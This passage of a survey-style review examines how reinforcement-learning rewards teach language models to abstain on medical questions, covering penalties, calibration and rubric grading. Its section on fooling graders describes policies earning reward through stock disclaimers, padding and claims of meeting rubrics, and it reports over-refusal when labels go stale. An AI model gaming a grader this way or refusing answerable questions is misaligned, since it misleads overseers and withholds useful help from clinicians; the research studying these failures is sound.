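If we deduct a total of 2 points for the delay and the interruption to the pharmacist's work, abstaining is worth −1.5 and the threshold falls to 75%. At three in the morning, the pharmacist may take an hour to ring back, delaying an urgent antibiotic. If we deduct 5 points for that, the threshold falls to 45%. In general, the threshold is s − k/(1 + λ), where s is the probability that the fallback gives the right answer and k is the number of points deducted for using it.

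With a threshold of 45%, the model would give some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. With these numbers, giving such an answer is better than abstaining, but both are bad choices. A sensible colleague would suggest a third, such as running the drugs through separate lines until the pharmacist calls back. A ternary reward has no separate value for such a reply, so the checking program would count it as either an abstention or a wrong answer.

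*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for abstaining as the value of passing the question to a human expert or a stronger model. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds the reward for abstaining. An abstention reward of 0.9 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. The model can also abstain partway through its reasoning. A small added network estimates, token by token, how likely the final answer is to be right, and generation stops once the estimate drops below the abstention reward. The paper tests this method, which leaves the language model unchanged, on mathematics and on avoiding toxic text. In a clinic, stopping early could also let a waiting clinician start the referral sooner.

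When Jha and colleagues set r below zero, they penalize the model for declining to answer. At r = −0.25, the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error. They chose their values of r to see how the models would behave and did not base them on any estimate of the harm a delay causes.

### Who should set the penalty?

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a wrong-answer penalty, λ, of about 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. At a λ of 100, a model should answer only if it has at least a 99% chance of being right, and their own small medical model already abstained on almost every question at 10. They advise developers to try several values of λ and compare the resulting wrong-answer rate, abstention rate and conditional accuracy. This is practical, but it bases the penalty on how one particular model behaves instead of on a judgement of how much worse an error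 is than a referral.

Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer causes, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, so that the same known rule applies to every model. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) A clear but arbitrary rule is good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but it is a poor basis for deciding which dose questions a hospital's model should answer.

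Different people in a hospital know the consequences of a wrong answer and of no answer. Pharmacists and safety teams see what happens after a wrong dose, patients bear the harm and the waiting, and ward managers know whether anyone will answer the phone at night. The developer usually trains the model before any of them are involved. The harm from a given error may be similar across hospitals, but the consequences of declining can change between the day shift and the night shift. This is a strong reason to let clinicians adjust the threshold for answering after training, instead of fixing it in the weights.

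A single λ also works badly when mistakes on different questions deserve different penalties. Suppose a wrong dose deserves a penalty of 20 and a mistake about how long a cold usually lasts deserves 1. The model should then answer the dose question only when it is at least 95% sure, and the cold question when it is at least 50% sure. Training with a λ of 5 sets the threshold at 83% for both. The model then states a dose when it is 90% sure, although at the proper penalty that answer scores 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.1 points on average. It also declines to answer the cold question when it is 70% sure, although answering would score 0.7 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

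In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, the model trained with the same error penalty used in scoring did better than the model trained with a different one. With no penalty for errors, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.89 points per problem, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.64. When each error carried a penalty of 10, their averages were −0.20 and 0.39, respectively.

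The obvious remedy is to attach a different penalty to each training question. The wording of a question usually shows whether it asks for a dose, so a policy could learn to require more confidence before answering dose questions, even if the prompt doesn't state the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues and Jha and colleagues used the same rewards for every medical question within a training run, so their experiments do not test this. Their rewards also penalize all errors equally, so a tenfold overdose loses as much as a harmless slip. If the penalty varied with the harm of the error, w in the formula would become the average harm of the wrong answers the model is likely to give, and the threshold would rise for questions where a mistake could be serious.

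*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts for difficulty. It starts from rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It then adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for each abstention, where p is the share of the policy's attempts at that question that were right. In a group of eight replies with two abstentions, each abstention gains 0.67 if one of the six attempts was right and loses 0.67 if five were.

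Pan and colleagues' adjustment changes sign at exactly 50%, so it pushes harder on either side of that threshold without moving it. They nonetheless present it as an improvement on a reward that fixes the threshold at 50%. In a single training run, the adjusted reward beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, on a score that combines abstention precision and recall. A difficult question is not necessarily a dangerous one, so adjusting for difficulty does not solve the problem of the dose and the cold.

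### Training one model for several penalties

For a hospital, one model that takes the penalty from its prompt would be cheaper than a separate model for each penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. For each training question, they drew a risk level t between 0 and 1 and told the model in the prompt to answer only if it was more than t confident. A right answer earned 1, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t), which puts the threshold for answering exactly at t. They also give an equivalent form that keeps rewards between −1 and 1: a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1.

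The model did not learn to use t. It abstained about as often whatever value of t the prompt contained. It declined too often at a t of 0, where it should have answered everything, and was still overconfident at a t of 1.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems, with the penalty for a wrong answer drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across five models trained separately, one for each penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model that was told the penalty. A model that ignores the stated penalty faces an average penalty of 3.6, so its best strategy is to answer any question only when it is at least 78% confident. The model that was told the penalty seems to have learned something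 close to this strategy.

Prompting alone does even less. Before any penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues raised the error penalty stated in their small medical model's prompt from 1 point to 5. Its abstention rate on MedMCQA should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces Wu and colleagues' failure to the step in which GRPO divides each reply's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each error loses 1 point at a risk level of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. The differences from the average become nine times as large, but so does the spread, so after the division each abstention counts for 1.73 and each error for −0.58 at both risk levels. The higher penalty therefore changes the update only in groups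 that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, which were rare and became rarer during training.

They fix this by leaving out the division. Without it, an error at a risk level of 0.99 would lose 99 points and outweigh everything else in the batch, so they shrink all three rewards together at high risk levels. In the fully shrunk version, a right answer earns 1 − t, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t, and the threshold is still t. Training starts with the original rewards, which teach the model to distinguish risk levels, and gradually moves to the shrunken ones, which keep training stable. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every risk level.

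With these changes, one four-billion-parameter model did follow the prompt. As the stated level rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its conditional accuracy from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that one model can adjust to several penalties, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy got only 81% on average. None of the eight benchmarks is a dedicated medical test, and He and colleagues trained on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with risk levels only up to 0.9. The division does not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, because their algorithm already left it out. The largest penalties may have dominated their training, but they did not test this.

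Wu and colleagues instead have the model report its confidence with every answer, so that a threshold can be chosen afterwards. They derive the reward from the ternary one. A model that reports confidence p would answer at every risk level up to p and abstain above it. Averaging the bounded rewards over all risk levels gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.49 if it reports 70%, but only 0.45 if it reports 50% or 90%. Because the reward favours accurate confidence, a hospital could apply a threshold of 95% to doses and 50% to general questions without retraining the model.

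This approach is weak at the high thresholds that medicine would need. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a confidence-reporting model on mathematics and compared it with their separately trained models. At a penalty of 10, the confidence-reporting model and the model trained for that penalty each answered just under 3% of problems wrongly, but the first declined 55% of problems and the second declined 34%. Coarse confidence reports would produce such a gap. In a separate study, He and colleagues found that their confidence-reporting model used only steps of 10 percentage points. With such steps, a threshold of 91% rejects every answer marked 90%, and no threshold can separate an answer with an 86% chance of being right from one with a 94% chance, because both would be reported as 90%.

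## How does a reward model learn which abstentions are justified?

A ternary reward works for exam questions because a program can check the policy's answers. Free clinical text rarely comes with an answer key, so a reward model for it has to learn from labelled examples of good and bad abstentions. Those labels depend on the policy as well as the question, because "I don't know" is the right reply only if the policy would otherwise have answered wrongly.

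### One question, two policies

Suppose a junior doctor asks which drug reverses dabigatran, an anticoagulant. The answer is idarucizumab, but a weak model may confuse it with andexanet alfa, which reverses some other anticoagulants. The table shows invented scores for four kinds of reply and the average score for two policies, one that names the right drug in 90% of its attempts and one that does so in 30%.

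| Reply | Score if the policy's answer is right | Score if it is wrong | Average at 90% | Average at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a drug outright | 1 | −3 | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| Names a drug and says to check it first | 0.7 | −1.5 | 0.48 | −0.84 |
| Says it is unsure and points to the hospital's reversal protocol | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the stronger policy, the replies rank in the order listed. For the weaker one, pointing to the protocol ranks first, followed by "I don't know", the hedged answer and the outright answer. The hedged answer scores best only when the policy is right about 77 to 83% of the time.

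Labels based on this ranking go out of date as the policy learns. Suppose a developer stores a label that ranks referring to the protocol above naming a drug, at a time when the policy names the right drug 30% of the time. If the policy later learns the drug, the stored label trains it to over-refuse. Labels made with a strong model and reused for a small one reward the small model for guessing. Developers can avoid these problems by renewing the labels during training, or by basing them on a feature of the question that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

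### Labels from an answer key and from the model's record

With an answer key, a program grades the policy's current answers in every batch, so there is no stored label to go stale.

The program reads only the chosen letter, however, so a nonsensical explanation would earn the same reward as a sound one. In an example from Jha and colleagues, one of their trained models chose "I don't know" on a MedMCQA question about vaccine vial monitors, which are labels that change colour with exposure to heat. The model explained that the question lacked context about what the device looks like. Jha and colleagues present this as a correct abstention on an underspecified question, although the answer key lists an answer. The question is badly worded, since it asks what the monitor indicates but most of the options compare colours.

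Earlier methods based their labels on which questions the model got right or wrong. R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2024, trains a model to decline the questions it previously got wrong and to answer the rest. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu et al., 2024) used the model's record of right and wrong answers as feedback for reinforcement learning. In a preference scheme of this kind, an answer ranks above a refusal on questions within the model's knowledge, and a refusal ranks above a wrong answer on the others.

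Labels made before training can go stale as the model changes. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, compared R-Tuning with newer methods on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others, none of them medical. R-Tuning did best on questions like those in training. But on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, the share of questions that the Llama model answered correctly fell from 68% before training to 26% after R-Tuning, which suggests that it refused many questions it could have answered. Stale labels are only part of the explanation, because a model trained by reinforcement learning with similarly coarse labels still answered 47% correctly.

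An and Xu's own scoring also relies on outdated labels. It classes each test question as known or unknown by whether the model answered it correctly before training, and it has no category for an unknown question that the trained model now answers correctly. Their method raised the Llama model's accuracy on the training domain from 49% to 59%, so at least a tenth of the questions must have moved from unknown to known.

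### Agreement among the model's replies

An and Xu's method, FISCORE, updates the label at every step by checking how consistent the policy's answers are. The policy generates ten short answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A smaller language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. An answer earns a point if it is marked "sure" and falls in a group of five or more, or if it is marked "unsure" and falls in a smaller group. An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention, although the reply still contains an answer that an application would have to hide.

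If six of ten replies to the dabigatran question name idarucizumab, three name andexanet alfa and one names vitamin K, the six that name idarucizumab should be labelled "sure" and the other four "unsure". A coarser reward computes one uncertainty score from the spread of all ten replies and gives them all the same label. FISCORE was more reliable than such a reward on all three outside test sets, for both models. With the Llama model on TriviaQA, FISCORE scored 71 out of 100 and the coarser reward scored 65, on a measure that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones.

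The model can also repeat the same mistake across its replies. If eight of the ten replies wrongly named andexanet alfa, this reward would favour sounding sure about it. An and Xu therefore add a separate reward for correct answers, so training still needs an answer key. When they set the weight of that reward to zero, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

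Agreement among replies also doesn't show whether a question is answerable. All ten replies could give the same enoxaparin dose without the kidney result, and each would earn its point for "sure".

### Questions with a known gap

No model can set that dose safely without the kidney result, however much it knows about enoxaparin. A label that records missing information therefore remains valid as the policy learns. *Abstain-R1* applies this idea to a Qwen model with three billion parameters. The model first learns from example replies in several fields, including medical reasoning, and then trains with rewards on mathematics problems, about 30% of which lack information needed to solve them.

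Every reply in the right format earns one point. The rest of the reward depends on the question:

- if the question is complete, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1;
- if something is missing, an answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the policy correctly explains the gap.

To check the explanation, a second small model compares it with a reference explanation written by a larger model.

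On a complete question, "I don't know" scores worse than a wrong answer, so this reward never favours abstaining out of ignorance. It trains the policy to detect gaps. Let u be the probability that something is missing, and q the probability that the policy would answer a complete version correctly. Abstaining with the right explanation earns u − (1 − u) on average, and answering earns q(1 − u). Abstaining is therefore better when

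u > (1 + q) ÷ (2 + q).

If q is 50%, the policy should abstain when it assigns more than a 60% probability to something being missing. If it cannot identify what is missing, the threshold rises to 83%.

*Abstain-R1* reports results for several versions of the training, on about 2,900 test questions:

| Version | Right answers, complete questions | "I don't know", complete questions | "I don't know", incomplete questions | "I don't know" with right explanation, incomplete questions |
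|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Example replies only | 55% | 17% | 52% | 37% |
| Reward only, no example replies | 53% | 13% | 65% | 9% |
| Both, no reward for explanations | 56% | 17% | 65% | 50% |
| Both, full reward | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| Both, no penalty for declining complete questions | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |

The reward for explanations raises the rate of correct explanations by only five percentage points. The example replies contribute far more, and without them the model learns to decline but rarely gives a reason. Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raise the rate of correct explanations from 1% to 44%. Removing the penalty for declining complete questions raises over-refusal from 20% to 36%.

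In medicine, a single reference explanation may be too narrow. A careful doctor might respond to the enoxaparin question by asking about recent bleeding or the platelet count. Both questions are sensible, but a verifier whose reference explanation is "kidney function is missing" would probably mark them wrong.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

When no program can check the replies, developers can train on pairs in which one reply is marked as better. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) did this with legal questions in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*. Each of their 1,918 training questions appears twice, once with the passage that answers it and once with a passage from an unrelated document. The answer is marked as better than a fixed refusal in the first case and worse in the second.

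The pairs need to include both cases where the model should abstain and cases where it should answer. Before training, the small model was told to refuse if the passage was insufficient. It refused 87% of the time with the wrong passage, but also 53% of the time with the right one. A hospital could build similar pairs from patient records, although another patient's record is much easier to spot than one missing a single test result.

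Maniyar and colleagues train the policy directly on the pairs. The alternative is to train a reward model first, which gives each reply y to a question x a score r(x, y). The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that reply A beats reply B:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

When the label prefers reply A to reply B, the loss is −ln P(A beats B). Suppose the label prefers a reply that asks for the kidney result to one that states a dose. If the request scores 2 points higher, its predicted chance of winning is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, its chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training raises its score and lowers the dose reply's score.

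The formula uses only the question and the reply, not the policy that wrote the reply. Suppose half of the pairs for the dabigatran question come from a strong policy and favour answering, and half come from a weak policy and favour abstaining. If the reward model cannot distinguish the right drug from the wrong one, the labels cancel out and it gives answers and abstentions the same score. If it can, it can rank the right answer first, the abstention second and the wrong answer last, whichever policy wrote them. The reward model's medical knowledge therefore limits how well it can score an abstention. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that estimate their uncertainty and give each score an upper and a lower bound. Training the policy on the lower bound would discourage replies that the reward model cannot score reliably.

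The loss also depends only on how often raters prefer one reply to another, not on how serious the errors are. If raters prefer an answer to an abstention in 90% of otherwise similar pairs, the two scores end up about 2.2 points apart, whether the answers in the other 10% contained harmless slips or recommended fatal doses. A developer who wants a particular penalty for errors has to add it separately.

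A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that trains a dedicated reward model for abstention in free clinical text. The search did not cover medical databases such as PubMed, so one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from general-purpose reward models and from checklists that physicians write for medical replies.

### Why confident wording scores higher

General-purpose reward models learn from people's preferences, and people tend to like confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Zhou and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to human raters' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave the same reply a higher score when it was followed by a higher stated confidence.

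Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say that a capable reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. They tested five open reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, on general reasoning and knowledge questions. They hedged answers by starting them with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

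All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these scores would learn to stop hedging, which would do the most harm on questions it gets wrong.

Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the reward model, without retraining it:

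1. Run the reward model on pairs of replies that differ only in the hedge.
2. Average its internal activations for the hedged replies and for the direct ones, and take the difference. This gives a direction that represents hedging.
3. For each new reply, remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction before computing the score.

After the correction, each reward model tended to score the hedged version higher when it had misidentified the right answer, and the direct version higher when it had identified the right answer. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

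A related correction for stated confidence was less dependable. For one Qwen-based reward model, it raised the correlation between the confidence label the model preferred and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For a Llama-based one, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10, while a half-strength version raised it to 0.33. A developer would need to tune the strength for each reward model.

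The experiments did not include training a policy on scores corrected for hedging. All the hedged replies contained an answer, so they do not show how a reward model would rank a reply that withholds one. With the correction, a policy would no longer lose points for hedging and might start to hedge everything. The subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this kind of effect, in which correcting one bias redirects training pressure elsewhere.

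Using clinicians as raters may not solve the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to compare treatment plans for 100 cases without knowing who or what had written them. The physicians chose the supervised model's plan in 51% of cases, the plan from a version with further reward training in 26%, and the original doctor's plan in 23%. They valued the supervised model's clearer reasoning and more feasible treatment, but found hallucinations in 18.6% of its plans, compared with 15.0% for the reward-trained version. That difference is small for 100 cases, and the study compared treatment plans, not abstentions. Still, a reward model trained on these choices would have learned to favour the model that hallucinated slightly more often.

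### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric replaces one overall preference with a checklist for each question. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares its design with HealthBench's. It reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that GPT-4.1 grades the replies. Some criteria check for caution, such as whether a reply requests a missing fact or clearly refers an emergency.

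In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such checklists for training. They assembled about 20,000 medical prompts with reference answers. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote 16 replies per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one version, the reward was the total weight of the criteria a reply met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. In another, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single mark from 1 to 10.

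The single-mark version did better. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used it to compare sources of rubrics, training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Machine-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the model writing them was given a reference answer, and 32.0% when it was not. Training with a mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric or reference answer, gave 23.9%. Machine-written rubrics can therefore match physicians' rubrics on this measure if the model writing them has a reference answer. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the gain may reflect how it grades.

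A rubric for the enoxaparin question might contain these criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use:

- asks for her kidney function (essential, 1.0)
- gives no fixed dose without it (pitfall, 0.9)
- explains that weight sets the size of each dose (important, 0.7)
- lists signs of bleeding to watch for (optional, 0.3)
- explains how to inject the drug (optional, 0.3)

A short reply that only asks for the kidney result meets the first two criteria and scores 1.9 out of 3.2, or 0.59. A long reply that prescribes 60 mg every 12 hours, and asks about her kidneys amid advice on bleeding and injections, meets every criterion except the second and scores 0.72. The rubric contains the right clinical judgement, but adding up the points gives the unsafe reply the higher score.

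A plain "I don't know" scores 0.28 here because it avoids the pitfall. Other formulas give no credit for that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one that subtracts points for mistakes and then raises any negative total to zero. An answer recommending a reckless dose then scores no lower than an "I don't know" that meets no criterion. As with the usual right-or-wrong reward, the policy can't lower its score by guessing instead of abstaining.

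Physicians write a rubric for each question before anyone knows which policy will answer it, so the rubric, like *Abstain-R1*'s labels, does not become outdated as the policy learns. It can reward a request for a missing test result, but it cannot reward a policy for declining a complete question that it would have got wrong.

### Disclaimers, padding and other ways to fool the grader

A model can easily add "Check with your doctor before taking any medicine" to its answers, and the advice applies to nearly every medical question. If a lenient grader credits this disclaimer as a request for the kidney result, or as advice on when to seek help, the policy earns reward by adding it to every reply, including those that state an unsafe dose. The reward keeps rising, but readers can no longer use the disclaimer to tell which answers are doubtful.

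Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often graders give credit of this kind. They trained a Qwen model on medical rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models checked the criteria for which the Qwen model had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

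Across medicine and science, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria had two parts, and the reply met only one. In another 18%, the grader inferred a statement that the reply never made, and in 21% it accepted the right topic in place of the specific point. A stock disclaimer could earn credit in any of these ways, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not count disclaimers separately. The results also cast doubt on the gains of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in training. In the later study, the policy trained with that grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

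Better grading does not correct the flaws in a rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who did not see it preferred the original model. The trained policy's replies were more complete, but they were less factually correct, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of this problem to adding up the criteria. An AI judge gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model two scores. Coverage measures how much of the detailed HealthBench rubrics the replies meet. Appropriateness measures how well they meet criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training on summed criteria raised coverage from 27 to 32, but it lowered appropriateness from 54 to 26 and made the replies four times as long. When a user wrote only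 that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required a referral that was not buried in text.

The reward had made this likely before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

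Their remedy, called ProRubric, groups criteria that belong together and gives credit only if a reply meets the whole group. It also adds a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care. If the two kidney criteria in the enoxaparin rubric form one group and the other three form a second, the ranking changes even without a failure condition:

| Reply | Criteria added up | Criteria grouped |
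|---|---|---|
| Asks only for the kidney result | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gives a dose, mentions the kidneys and adds other advice | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| "I don't know" | 0.28 | 0 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26 to 37 and coverage from 32 to 35. Appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's 54, because a reply can still make up for one failed group by satisfying others. Shortening the replies by 42% barely helped. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 queries from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length. This reduces the benefit of padding but does not ensure that a short reply contains the decision that matters.

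Several other defences could work against stock disclaimers:

- *Require evidence.* *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that raised their scores by claiming that their replies were correct or met the rubric. When a judge regraded the flagged replies, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A grader that must quote the request for a kidney result can't easily pass off "check with your doctor" as one.
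- *Compare with near misses.* *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that policies gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases, or appended rare diseases to every case. The remedy was to check each diagnosis against closely related wrong ones and penalise it if it matched most of them. A developer could test a caveat in the same way, by pairing the question with a version that includes the kidney result. A caveat that fits both versions equally well is a stock phrase.
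- *Change or repair the rubric.* *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in the criteria before training begins. It also describes an existing method, Rubric Dropout, that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on exactly the same list twice.
- *Plant a bias on purpose.* *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses graders with known biases to study how exploitation starts. A planted preference for disclaimers would show how quickly a policy finds it, and whether the developer's monitoring notices.

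None of these studies measured stock disclaimers directly, so their value against this trick is still an inference. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a simpler method also did surprisingly well. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies from the same rubric collection, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66, above both the untrained model and ProRubric, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it also lowered the model's MedQA accuracy from 65% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

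## What does training do to errors and coverage on medical questions?

Two experiments trained small language models on MedMCQA with ternary rewards. In both, a strong enough incentive to abstain cut the wrong-answer rate by more than half, but the models also gave far fewer right answers. How worthwhile this is depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. It also depends on the alternatives, because having an untrained model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold can have a similar effect.

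### One small model at five penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, on 25,600 MedMCQA questions. Each prompt listed the four answers, an "I don't know" option and the scoring rule. They did five separate training runs, with the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

All five runs started from a model that had already been trained briefly with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. That training raised its accuracy from 33% to 48%, almost entirely because the model stopped running out of space before it reached an answer, so it probably learned little new medicine.

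The researchers tested the models on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set, which was not used in training. A typical MedMCQA question asks for a fact in 11 words, while a typical MedQA question describes a patient in 114 words. The table shows averages over each model's 16 attempts at every question. Its right-answer column is coverage minus wrong answers.

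| Test set | λ | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 21.1% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| MedMCQA | 5 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| MedQA | 0 | 100% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| MedQA | 1 | 75.6% | 42.8% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| MedQA | 2 | 26.0% | 18.9% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
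| MedQA | 5 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

The fifth model, trained with a penalty of 10, declined more than 99% of the questions in both sets.

With a penalty of 5, the model gave fewer than one wrong answer per 100 questions. But it answered only seven of every 100, and about one in eight of those answers was wrong, so it would be unusable in a clinic. We can infer little about larger models from these coverage figures, because their accuracy before training is very different. The best model that Mohamadi and colleagues tested without any training got 94% of MedQA right.

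Conditional accuracy on MedQA stayed within three points of its MedMCQA value at every penalty above zero, even though the model had trained only on short factual questions. Coverage was less stable. Although the unpenalised model was only slightly more accurate on MedQA, the model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 76% of MedQA questions, compared with 54% of MedMCQA questions. Its wrong-answer rate therefore rose from 22% to 33%. A hospital that chose a penalty based on the error rate for one type of question could see 50% more errors on another.

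Both tests consist of exam questions with the right answer among the options. They measure whether a model abstains when it doesn't know something, but not whether it abstains when a patient's question leaves out a fact the answer depends on.

### What each avoided error costs

The table below shows how many right answers are lost and how many errors are avoided per 100 MedMCQA questions when the penalty goes up a step. The fourth column gives the number of right answers lost per error avoided, and the fifth gives the same ratio for MedQA.

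| Change in λ | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Right answers lost per error avoided | Same ratio, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1 to 2 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2 to 5 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 2.26 | 2.25 |

The amount given up to avoid each error more than triples from the first step to the last. It is almost identical on the two exams, although the models' coverage differs between them.

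Declining questions at random would have lost more right answers for each error avoided. Half of the unpenalised model's answers are right, so withholding some at random loses one right answer per error avoided. At the next step, 59% of the answers are right and random withholding loses 1.46 per error avoided. At the last step it loses 3.07. The trained models lost between 65 and 74% as many as random withholding would have, so their abstentions were better than random, but not by a wide margin.

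The ratio in the fourth column is also the penalty at which switching from one model to the next breaks even. Replacing the model trained at a penalty of 2 with the one trained at 5 makes sense only if an error does more harm than 2.26 right answers do good. The next table shows whether each model is the best choice at the penalty it was trained with. It scores the MedMCQA results in points per 100 questions, calculated as right answers minus the penalty times wrong answers.

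| Model trained with | Scored at λ = 0 | Scored at λ = 1 | Scored at λ = 2 | Scored at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50.1 | 0.2 | −49.8 | −199.5 |
| λ = 1 | 31.9 | 10.0 | −11.9 | −77.5 |
| λ = 2 | 15.9 | 10.7 | 5.5 | −10.0 |
| λ = 5 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Three of the four models outscore the others at the penalty they were trained with. The exception is the model trained with a penalty of 1, which scores 10.0 at that penalty, slightly below the 10.7 of the model trained with a penalty of 2. On MedQA the gap is a little wider, with scores of 10.0 and 11.9. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers trained only one model per penalty.

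One reason to take the exception seriously, though, is that the model trained with a penalty of 1 seems to answer slightly too often. A penalty of 1 sets the answering threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 2 sets it at 67%. If both models followed their thresholds, the answers that only the penalty-1 model gives should be right between 50 and 67% of the time. The second table implies they were right 49% of the time (16.0 out of 32.7), assuming the more cautious model answers a subset of the same questions.

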